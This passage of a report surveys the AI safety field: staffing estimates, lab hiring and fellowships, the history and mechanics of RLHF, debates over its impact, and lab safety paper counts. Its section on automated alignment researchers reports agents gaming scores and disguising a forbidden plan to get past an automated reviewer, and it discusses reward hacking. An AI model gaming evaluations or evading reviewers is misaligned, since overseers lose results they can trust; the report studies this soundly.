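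Some estimates of the field are much larger. Ryan Kidd put the whole field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents in a forum comment. Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, a fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, many of them at labs. He mentioned the figure in passing and didn't break it down, but if he is right, the labs account for less than a fifth of the field even by Glass.ai's count.

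| Safety staff at the labs | Size of the field | Labs' share |
|---|---|---|
| McAleese: 85 at three labs | 604, technical research only | 14% |
| Glass.ai: 373 at four labs | 892, with only technical research counted outside the labs | 42% |
| Glass.ai: 373 at four labs | About 1,370, with non-technical work included | 27% |
| Glass.ai: 373 at four labs | 2,000 to 4,000, by Kidd's estimate | 9% to 19% |

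A count of alignment researchers should probably exclude security and misuse staff, both inside and outside the labs. The labs' share would then be closer to 14% than to 42%, though most likely above 14%, because McAleese's figures for the labs look low and are more than a year old. Kidd said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around the start of 2026, that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. At that rate, any count of the team is out of date within months. He also said that two organisations outside the labs, MATS and the non-profit FAR.AI, were doubling every year.

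All these figures weight researchers equally. A member of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, estimated in a comment there that more than half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier labs, but gave no calculation. By simple headcount, the labs would need more than 519 safety staff to employ over half of the technical field, about 40% more than Glass.ai found. The labs plausibly employ more than their share of the strongest researchers, since they can choose among many applicants, but nobody has measured this.

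### What the labs look for

The formal requirements are modest. For full-time jobs in general, Anthropic requires a bachelor's degree in a related field or equivalent experience. For a safety fellowship whose applications closed in January 2026, it required fluent Python and looked for a strong technical background in a subject such as computer science, mathematics, physics or cybersecurity. Experience with machine learning experiments, language models or open-source software was an advantage. Anthropic also wanted applicants motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. People from the safety community will find this easy to show, but anyone who has thought seriously about the subject could show it too.

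In the same advertisement, Anthropic described AI research as an empirical science with as much in common with physics and biology as with traditional computer science. It said its staff worked as one team on a few large projects rather than on "smaller and more specific puzzles". The early safety community, by contrast, admired theorists who worked alone.

Job titles don't show how many safety staff are engineers and how many are scientists. Glass.ai had to consider people called simply "member of technical staff", a title that can cover either. At the end of 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from across AI safety, and found that frontier labs treat safety research and its implementation as separate jobs. Researchers test new ideas, and implementers build the successful ones into products. The implementers have to make a model less likely to produce harmful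 answers without making it worse at writing code, following instructions or getting facts right.

Implementation requires years of software engineering experience, and outsiders can't practise it without access to the labs' systems. The labs therefore fill these jobs mostly with engineers they already employ. Transferring this way is probably the easiest route into AI safety for someone with no connection to LessWrong or effective altruism. Discussions of who belongs to the field rarely mention these engineers, and none of the published figures count them separately.

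For research, employers mainly want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing research programme, whom MATS calls iterators. Kidd described them to The Cognitive Revolution as "scientists and engineers" with good judgement about what to try next, and named Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of DeepMind as examples. He said that almost nobody hires people to invent new research programmes from theoretical arguments, because anyone good at this is already well known and often runs an organisation. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected people who can do this to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments.

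Employers also prefer experienced people. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs that eight safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Eleven of the advertisements stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years. Anthropic's public job listings, most of which have nothing to do with safety, had almost the same share of early-career roles.

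The people MATS interviewed blamed a shortage of supervisors. An organisation may have money for ten more junior researchers but nobody to guide them, so it hires the few who need little guidance. Kidd had heard of one manager in Anthropic's alignment science team with 18 people reporting to them.

Because a bad hire uses up scarce supervision, employers want evidence from someone who has worked with the candidate. According to MATS, employers learned more from direct collaboration or a strong reference from a trusted colleague than from credentials, interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, because "every professor says their students are brilliant", but they took an evaluation from a known safety researcher seriously.

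This supports the charge of insularity. A good physicist whose referees are unknown in AI safety starts behind a slightly weaker candidate who has spent three months with a well-known mentor. Employers have a sensible reason for this preference, and academic departments also rely on references from people they know, but it favours people already in the network. The finding calls for some caution because MATS spoke to people at many kinds of organisation, not only the labs. MATS also has an interest in concluding that mentors' references matter, since its fellows leave with one.

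### From MATS to the labs

MATS fellows spend twelve weeks on a research project in Berkeley or London, and most can then successfully apply for a six-to-twelve-month extension. The programme began in late 2021 with five participants. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 people had taken part by summer 2026.

Its selection process resembles that of a machine learning employer. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in the summer of 2026. After a first screening, MATS used an AI system to grade applicants for experimental research and combined the grades into a score:

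score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

R stands for research skills, T for technical execution and S for soft skills. T is a weighted average of machine learning engineering (0.50), software engineering (0.30) and mathematics (0.20). Mathematics therefore makes up 7% of the total score (0.35 × 0.20), and the two kinds of engineering make up 28%. MATS has a separate track for theory, but someone with the training of an early MIRI researcher would get little credit for that training in this score.

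MATS also multiplies R by 1 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the projects they want to join, by 0.85 if it is from a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it is distant. If two applicants have 80 out of 100 for everything, the one with directly relevant experience ends up with 80 and the one from a distant field with 64. About 600 people with the highest scores went on to the next stage, where they applied to particular mentors, who decided the final ranking. Applicants benefit from the multiplier if they are familiar with the research topic, as a doctoral student at any university could be.

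Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the fellows' median age was 27, that about 15% had a PhD, and that 20% had not finished a first degree. The programme is more open to young people without doctorates than academic machine learning is.

The number of fellows who go on to the labs is harder to find. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and it names Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among their employers, but it doesn't give a number for any of them. Its analysis of an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 lists between 50% and 100% of each cohort's respondents as being at a frontier lab, but these percentages can't be taken at face value. In the most recent cohort, 94% of the 18 respondents were at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier lab, which is possible only if the categories overlap almost completely.

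A rough calculation makes the figures look even less likely. MATS had about 446 alumni at the start of 2026. If 80% of them had worked at frontier labs, that would be about 357 people, nearly as many as all the safety staff Glass.ai found at four companies. MATS warns that answering was voluntary and that successful people were more likely to answer.

Even a reliable figure for lab employment would need some interpretation, because the general figures don't separate safety work from building more capable models, and a fellow who joins a lab may do either or both. In an earlier survey, from 2024, MATS found that 49% of the alumni who responded were working or interning on alignment or on AI control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. But two alumni described jobs at Anthropic in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts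 of text, and one of them combined this with alignment work.

Evan Hubinger, for example, was a research fellow at MIRI when he mentored Johannes Treutlein for MATS in 2022, and he later moved to Anthropic. Treutlein began a doctorate at Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. Hubinger also mentored Nina Panickssery, a 2023 fellow whose MATS paper won an award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. She joined Anthropic too, and the company later listed her as a potential mentor for its own fellowship. Panickssery meets the usual standard of mainstream machine learning and also came through the safety community, so she would be hard to place in a simple count of insiders and outsiders.

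In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 said it had given them professional connections and 21 said their mentor had provided a reference. This fits what employers told MATS about the value of a reference from someone they know.

### The labs' own fellowships

Anthropic now trains many of its recruits itself. Its Fellows Program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would spend six months on safety research with mentors from the company. The fellowship now lasts four months and is much larger. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic reported more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning.

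Fellows in the cohorts that Anthropic advertised for 2026 received $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. The stipend was about three times that of MATS, though MATS also provides meals and help with housing. Fellows choose from projects that mentors propose and develop them together, usually aiming for a public result such as a paper. Most fellows work with open-source models and services that anyone can buy, so they get Anthropic's advice but little access to its internal systems.

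The programme is a major source of staff. Anthropic's advertisement for the 2026 cohorts said that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. Anthropic later said that over 35% of past fellows had joined the company to work full time on safety. This doesn't necessarily show a decline, because the first figure is for offers, which some people turn down. If 150 of the 200 fellows had finished by then, more than 50 would have joined, which is more than McAleese's estimate for the whole company in 2025. So either his estimate was much too low or the team has changed a great deal since.

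These numbers come from Anthropic, which hasn't published what the fellows did before the fellowship. It says that successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, but many of them could also have been regular readers of LessWrong or former MATS fellows. The 35% hiring rate shows that the fellowship is an effective route into Anthropic, but not whether it brings in new kinds of people.

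The fellowship has also expanded beyond safety. By September 2026 it had tracks in security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice for engineering students on a University of Southern California careers page. Such a notice can reach students who have never heard of the Alignment Forum.

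OpenAI (2026) announced its pilot Safety Fellowship later, in April 2026, three years after it appealed to machine learning researchers to join Superalignment. The fellowship is for outside researchers and runs from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI was especially interested in work that was "empirically grounded" and useful to the wider research community. Its listed topics included ethics, privacy, robustness and the oversight of AI agents. It invited social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction to apply, as well as computer scientists. Fellows receive a stipend, computing support and a mentor, but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. The first fellows are still in the program, so there is no hiring rate yet.

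Both companies say they value ability over credentials, and both ask for references. Constellation, a Berkeley research centre, manages applications for Anthropic's fellowship and provides desks for its fellows, and OpenAI's fellows can work there too. McAleese lists Constellation as part of the technical safety field, with 18 staff. A newcomer who joins either fellowship from a physics department may therefore spend several months in a building full of AI safety researchers. Transformer's complaint that funders and researchers share the same few buildings applies to these programmes too, even if the fellows come from elsewhere.

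### Recruits from mainstream machine learning

The labs have also hired researchers who made their names outside the safety community, such as Anca Dragan at DeepMind. Several of the potential mentors whom Anthropic listed for its 2026 fellows had similar careers. Sam Bowman was a professor at New York University who worked on language processing and helped create widely used benchmarks. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein worked at Google and co-wrote the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators. Nicholas Carlini, also from Google, is a computer security researcher known for breaking other people's defences for machine learning systems.

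These appointments are a change from DeepMind's early safety team, which by Ngo's account mostly hired people without traditional machine learning backgrounds. They involve only three or four people in a staff of hundreds, but senior researchers have more influence than their numbers suggest because they choose projects and supervise newcomers. A researcher like Carlini, who is known for showing that published methods don't work, is also unlikely to accept a safety result just because his colleagues like the conclusion. But the labs recruit famous people in every part of their research, and no lab has published the share of its safety staff who came from academia or other machine learning groups.

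Hiring from universities weakens research outside the labs. Bowman led an alignment research group at New York University, and McAleese lists the group as having five people and closing in 2024. It was one of the few outside groups that could have checked the work of the lab that hired him.

The newcomers also mentor in the community's training programmes. The Cognitive Revolution lists Carlini as a mentor at MATS, so he now helps choose and train the fellows whom the labs may hire next.

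## How did alignment research become experimental work on language models?

The labs now want safety researchers who can quickly run experiments on language models, but little alignment research in 2016 involved such experiments. Paul Christiano, who worked on safety at OpenAI until early 2021, provided much of the reasoning for the change. He also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. RLHF became a standard way to align language models and was one of the methods used to train ChatGPT. People in the field still disagree about whether it did more to improve safety or to speed up the AI race.

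### Christiano's case for prosaic alignment

In November 2016 Christiano put the chance that people would build AGI with known methods, such as larger-scale deep learning, at more than 10%. They might then have very powerful systems without having learned anything new about how intelligence works. He gave the example of an organisation that runs itself using reinforcement learning, with profit as its reward. It might sell cheaper products than its human competitors, but it might also manipulate governments and extort money. Its shareholders would benefit only while they controlled its computers and its reward. Reinforcement learning could maximise something easy to calculate, such as profit, but nobody knew how to make it do what people wanted.

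Christiano thought researchers would gain little by waiting until such systems existed. If they worked now on the design they considered most likely, and it had a probability *p* of being the right one, knowing the design in advance would make their work at most 1/*p* times as productive. For a *p* of one quarter, that is at most four times. Christiano also guessed that alignment work would matter perhaps ten times more if AI arrived within 15 years than if it came later, and AI that arrived so soon would probably use known methods. Even failure would be useful, because strong evidence that nobody could align such systems might persuade AI researchers to change course.

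His basic plan was for people to judge what an AI system does and to train the system towards the actions they judged best. The obvious difficulty is that people can't judge everything. A system might write a program too long for anyone to read, or design a machine on principles that nobody understands. By about 2018 there were three proposals for scalable oversight, which would let people judge such work:

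- **Iterated amplification** was Christiano's proposal. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives them to copies of an AI assistant and combines the answers. Researchers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole group, and repeat the process with copies of the new one.
- **Debate** was Geoffrey Irving's. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. If each exposes the other's mistakes, the judge only has to check the step they disagree about.
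- **Recursive reward modelling** was Jan Leike's. People train assistants on tasks that they can judge, and then use those assistants to help them judge harder tasks.

In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo suggests that the three may be equivalent, and he considers debate the only one with substantial theoretical results. He also agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that, in amplification, the hard part of the problem reappears in how the copies interact. A group of assistants may do something dangerous even if each one is safe.

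All three proposals would train AI systems on human judgements, which are expensive. Before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this was impractical, so they had little interest in what might go wrong with it later. He therefore set out to show that the simplest version worked.

### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts with a language model that can already give passable answers. People see two of its answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Nobody can pay people to compare every answer the model produces during training, so researchers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, *r*. The difference between two scores determines the probability that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

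P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It turns zero into 0.5, so two answers with equal scores have an equal chance of winning. Researchers then adjust the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible across all the comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Suppose the preferred answer has a score of 1.2 and the rejected one a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, so the reward model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the person had chosen the other answer, the model would have given that choice a probability of 0.27, and the loss would have been 1.31. The loss is therefore largest when the model confidently predicts the wrong choice. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. This means the reward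 model learns which answers people prefer, but not whether any of them is good enough.

In the last stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. If this goes on for long enough, it goes wrong. The reward model has learned from ordinary answers, and the language model will eventually find strange ones that get high scores although people would dislike them. This is a case of reward hacking, one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Researchers reduce it by subtracting a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

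training signal = r(answer) − β log(p_new(answer) / p_start(answer))

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the new model is ten times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.23. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the starting model, which makes it less able to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

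Yudkowsky had argued for years that a system would exploit any flaw in its objective. According to a discussion in the comments on *What just happened?*, he was pleased with an early OpenAI paper that used RLHF to summarise text. The researchers had foreseen that the method would break down under too much optimisation, and they measured how much it could withstand. He called this unprecedented at the time. The safety community had lacked results like this, which quantified a failure that people had previously only argued about.

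### From toy tasks to InstructGPT

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, recalled that he initially considered using a program to imitate human feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that real people would make a more compelling demonstration. The first experiments taught simulated agents simple behaviours. In mid-2017 Christiano also tried the method on a language model, but the results weren't promising enough to continue. In 2018 Irving started a larger team to apply RLHF to language models, which finished its first project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, and some of its members began adapting the method for OpenAI's products.

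*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. OpenAI collected prompts from customers and from people it paid to label data. The labellers wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. Then they ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

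Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. So for ordinary requests, a modest amount of human feedback improved answers more than a hundredfold increase in size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of what to do. But labellers could judge these answers for themselves, so the result is little evidence about the tasks for which Christiano, Irving and Leike had designed scalable oversight.

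### Anthropic's argument for working on large models

In 2021 Anthropic made a general argument for this style of research in "A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment". The paper argued that earlier researchers had to study substitutes for capable, general-purpose AI, but that large language models allowed researchers to work on alignment directly, by training an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless.

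The 2021 argument works if aligning a chatbot is an easier version of aligning a system more capable than its overseers. If the problems are different in kind, the chatbot is another substitute for the real problem, though a more useful one than an Atari game. The argument doesn't provide a way to tell which is true, and later experiments on chatbots can't settle the question either, because overseers can still check most of the chatbots' answers.

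Anthropic then trained its assistant with RLHF, much as OpenAI had trained InstructGPT. "Constitutional AI" replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from an AI system. Anthropic's researchers also used models to write tests for other models and to search for harmful behaviour. Ngo points out that Christiano, Irving and Leike had all justified RLHF as a first step towards better methods of oversight, and he says the next step more or less never came. He thinks Anthropic now uses AI assistance too widely to know whether its models are deceiving it. He doesn't offer a test of this, and Anthropic still has a team working on scalable oversight. But none of the 2018 proposals has come close to RLHF's practical success.

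### Ngo's charge and Christiano's defence

Ngo accuses researchers of advancing AI capabilities under the name of alignment until the distinction between the two lost most of its meaning. In *What just happened?* he argues that the experiments soon had little to do with the theories behind them. For example, Christiano's case for amplification relied on the safety of imitating people, but the papers on language models added reinforcement learning because it improved performance. Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same work. He also complains that "harmless" came to mean politically inoffensive, since Anthropic's main examples of harm concerned subjects such as gender bias and gay marriage.

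Christiano published his defence of RLHF research in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out. He argued that most fields progress by solving real problems one at a time, and that few people would care about a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody had built it and seen the flaw. Debate and recursive reward modelling needed much of the same machinery as RLHF. He also argued that a safety community that avoided everything useful would have no engineering experience when it had to put its own ideas into practice. He compared slowing AI down by keeping it unhelpful to opposing a better tax code so that people will hate taxes more.

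Christiano wrote that progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment, and that researchers should show which failures their work addresses. Ngo agrees with him on this point, and complains that hardly anyone held the labs to that standard.

Part of the disagreement is factual, including how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano replied that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained the model to imitate good conversations. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

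The commenters compared two OpenAI models from 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers rated highest, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. But the two models may have learned from different data. Both relied on human ratings, so the comparison can't show what would have happened without human feedback.

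Ngo's evidence on this point is weaker than he suggests. He quotes the InstructGPT result against Christiano and adds in brackets that the losing 175-billion-parameter model had also learned from human demonstrations. But *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* identifies the losing model as GPT-3. In the chart Ngo cites, OpenAI did compare every model with a 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations, but that is a separate comparison. The result he quotes therefore shows that demonstrations and rankings together outweighed model size, which is compatible with Christiano's view that demonstrations alone would have been nearly enough. Ngo also cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which gave unhinged answers and, he says, was not trained with RLHF. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, that claim was an outsider's guess.

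Demis Hassabis's account is better evidence for Ngo's view. Hassabis did not expect RLHF to work on DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, so he had no reason to exaggerate its importance when he later said that the raw models were not compelling to talk to and that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." RLHF probably mattered more to the success of chatbots than Christiano allowed, although nobody has published the controlled comparison that would settle the question.

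They also disagree about whether someone else would soon have done the same work. Christiano said that John Schulman's team built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have tried RLHF or something just as good. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have stopped if people had made a strong case against the work. Ngo added that the most likely competitors were other researchers who said they were working on alignment. The history of the labs supports him. Irving went from OpenAI to DeepMind, and Amodei and his colleagues went from OpenAI to Anthropic, so the three labs did not discover independently that RLHF was useful. This makes it less certain that others would have adopted the method quickly, but it doesn't show that they would have missed it for long.

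In early 2023, Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the size of the effect than the tone of their exchange suggests. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, an increase of 2% to 5% on his estimate of the total, $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was happy to accept that. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI one to four weeks closer, and that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. Habryka expected more harm, because he thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI. Ngo notes that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, but nobody can say how much of that investment was due to ChatGPT.

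Better data would not settle the rest of the dispute, which concerns what is probably the weakest part of Christiano's defence. He argued that holding back RLHF would create an "overhang", a store of easy improvements that companies would later use up all at once, so AI would advance more slowly at first and then dangerously fast. Ngo replies that safety researchers have used this argument to justify speeding up almost every part of AI development, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defends much of Christiano's record in the comments on *What just happened?*, concedes that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect.

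Christiano and Ngo disagree most deeply about how researchers should decide what to work on. Christiano tries to estimate a project's good and bad effects and compare them. Ngo thinks such estimates are so uncertain that people, especially inside AI companies, will arrive at the answer that suits them. He would rather they chose research aimed at scientific understanding. This is a judgement about how honest people are with themselves, and the same evidence about ChatGPT could fit either view. When a commenter told Ngo that Yudkowsky had approved of the work on RLHF, Ngo said this moved him a little towards thinking it had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight.

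Marks also defended the researchers' decision to work on plain RLHF before debate. Without RLHF results for comparison, he argued, they could not have known whether a success with debate came from the debating or whether the human judgements alone would have been enough. This is a standard argument in mainstream machine learning, where a new method has to beat a simpler one. Ngo answered that asking whether a method works yields very little information, and that researchers should investigate surprising behaviour until they can explain it. He still wants experiments, but ones that resemble natural science more than engineering.

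### Automated alignment researchers

By 2026 the engineering style of research had become routine enough for researchers to hand some of it to AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built "automated alignment researchers" from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Chen was an Anthropic fellow, and Kirchner is on the company's staff. The researchers chose ten failures for these agents to reduce in a small model that anyone can download. The failures included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests).

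Five agents worked on a failure at the same time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the model and posted the result on a leaderboard, and the other agents could build on the code. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions. Chen and colleagues had in effect automated the routines of a machine learning group, with its benchmarks, shared code and papers.

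The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the system combined the results using a geometric mean. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would get zero. The system also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

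The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and helped with almost every failure when another AI system tried to provoke it in conversation. But the failures did not disappear, and in two sets of runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

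Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had up to eight hours and earned $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents. The human researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably owed something to luck. In a more informative second experiment, thirty runs began with a human idea and thirty with whatever the agents chose, and both groups did about equally well. For problems like these, starting with a good idea seems to matter less than being able to test many.

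In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model, trained on about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. MIRI's theorists had once asked how a machine could justify trusting a more intelligent successor. In this experiment a weaker model helped train a stronger one, but people still relied on tests they had set up themselves to judge whether to trust the result.

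Ngo objects that making AI better at alignment research is extremely similar to making it better at capabilities research. The design of these experiments supports him, because the same agents could search for ways to make a model more capable if someone replaced the safety benchmarks with tests of programming ability.

### What researchers can hand over

People can give such a system a problem only if they already know how to measure it, and one measure is not enough. When Chen and colleagues let the agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The agents also can't work on failures that are new or too rare to show up in a benchmark.

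Tests also have to be quick and use little compute. The agents could make so many attempts because each took about half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days, and agents studying those failures could try far fewer ideas. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

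The agents must also be unable to fake success. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, it used training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from these attempts. But the agents and the system that confirmed the cases were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the system may have missed tricks that the agents would have judged acceptable. The agents also made little effort to avoid detection, and a system that tried harder might be caught less often.

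The hardest requirement is that researchers must be able to detect mistakes without relying on judgement alone. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could fail even if no AI system sabotages it. Many important alignment tasks are vague, and people can't reliably check the results. Humans and AI reviewers might then miss the same systematic errors, and a company could release a misaligned system believing it was aligned. Benchmarks reduce this danger for failures such as sycophancy, but they can't establish that a new theory of alignment is correct.

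Chen and colleagues accept this limit and give scalable oversight as an example of a task too hard to supervise. Irving, who co-wrote the warning, proposed debate in 2018 to help people judge work they could not check themselves. Researchers would need such a method before they could safely have AI search for one.

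## What do lab safety teams study, and what do they leave out?

Published papers are the best public record of what the labs' safety teams work on, although the labs don't publish all their research. The most careful count of these papers covers January 2022 to July 2024, a period in which ChatGPT came out and the labs turned to chatbots.

### Eighty papers from three labs

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) looked for papers by Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI that could help people build AI systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through accidents or misuse. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author listed one of the companies as an affiliation. Eighty papers qualified. (The figures here are from the corrected version, because a bug in their code had left some papers out of the first.) They assigned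 each paper to the best fit among eleven categories, two of which stayed empty.

| Approach | What researchers try to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on human judgements, including judgements of work that is hard to check | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it | 19 |
| Robustness | Make models behave acceptably when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 |
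| Safety evaluations | Test models for dangerous abilities or inclinations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether models try to gain power or resources, and prevent it | 3 |
| Honest AI | Get models to report accurately what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Develop other kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe | 2 |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
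| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple misaligned models on purpose and test remedies on them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control | Keep a model from doing harm even if it is misaligned | 0 |

The first four approaches account for 69 of the 80 papers, or 86%. Agent foundations, MIRI's old subject, is only one part of "safety by design", which has two papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that agent foundations has shrunk elsewhere too, from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025.

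The two zeros are easy to misread. DeepMind had a team working on game theory and interactions between agents, and had helped create Melting Pot, a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate. The count excluded this work for reasons such as a title without the right keywords or a first author who worked elsewhere. Control was a new idea, and Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that used the term in this sense.

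### Commercial reasons to study safety

Because some research stays unpublished, Delaney and colleagues also asked which approaches a company would have reason to pursue anyway. They considered whether each approach would improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They left out the values of staff and managers because they could not tell how those values would affect the choice of research.

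Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and closely related methods make a chatbot more helpful, less likely to offend customers and less likely to produce text that the law forbids. Debate and iterated amplification do not yet improve any product, so Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect them in favour of methods that bring benefits sooner. A lab could therefore publish many papers in the largest category while doing little work on overseeing systems more capable than people.

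Companies also have a commercial reason to work on robustness, since they can sell more reliable systems for use in surgery or driverless cars. The count of ten papers may understate this work, because companies may not publish a defence if doing so would help attackers get round it. Safety evaluations help a company satisfy regulators, and companies may prefer to develop the tests themselves to influence what regulators ask for. They also have a reason to make the tests easy to pass. Paying outsiders to write the tests only partly solves this, because a company can hire whoever writes easier ones. Delaney and colleagues therefore wanted governments and philanthropists to fund research on evaluations even though the labs were already doing it.

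Companies have weaker, and sometimes negative, incentives to pursue the approaches with few papers. Publicity about a deliberately misaligned model may alarm the public. A court may also be more likely to find a company negligent if there is evidence that it knew how its products might fail. Restraining an AI agent's pursuit of power could make the agent worse at ordinary work such as managing a supply chain. When systems from several companies cause an accident together, it may be hard to assign blame, so each company has less to lose. Safety by design might require a company to give up deep learning, the method behind all its products.

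Interpretability doesn't fit this pattern well. Customers rarely notice it, it benefits products only indirectly, and a company might fear that progress would hasten laws requiring AI decisions to be explainable. It still came second, and Anthropic produced 12 of the interpretability papers, well over half. Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's values and history may explain this better than commercial incentives. If so, what a lab studies depends partly on who founded it, a factor their analysis deliberately left out.

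They predicted that companies would do more research on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly unless someone else funded them. The British research agency ARIA had already put £59 million into one kind of safety by design, AI with mathematical guarantees of safety.

A second count supports part of this picture. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which covers papers up to March 2025 and includes other companies such as Meta and Microsoft, found that corporate safety research was concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation. It found little research on risks that arise after a system is in use, a subject Delaney and colleagues had excluded. It also found a notable absence of work on the safety of AI agents.

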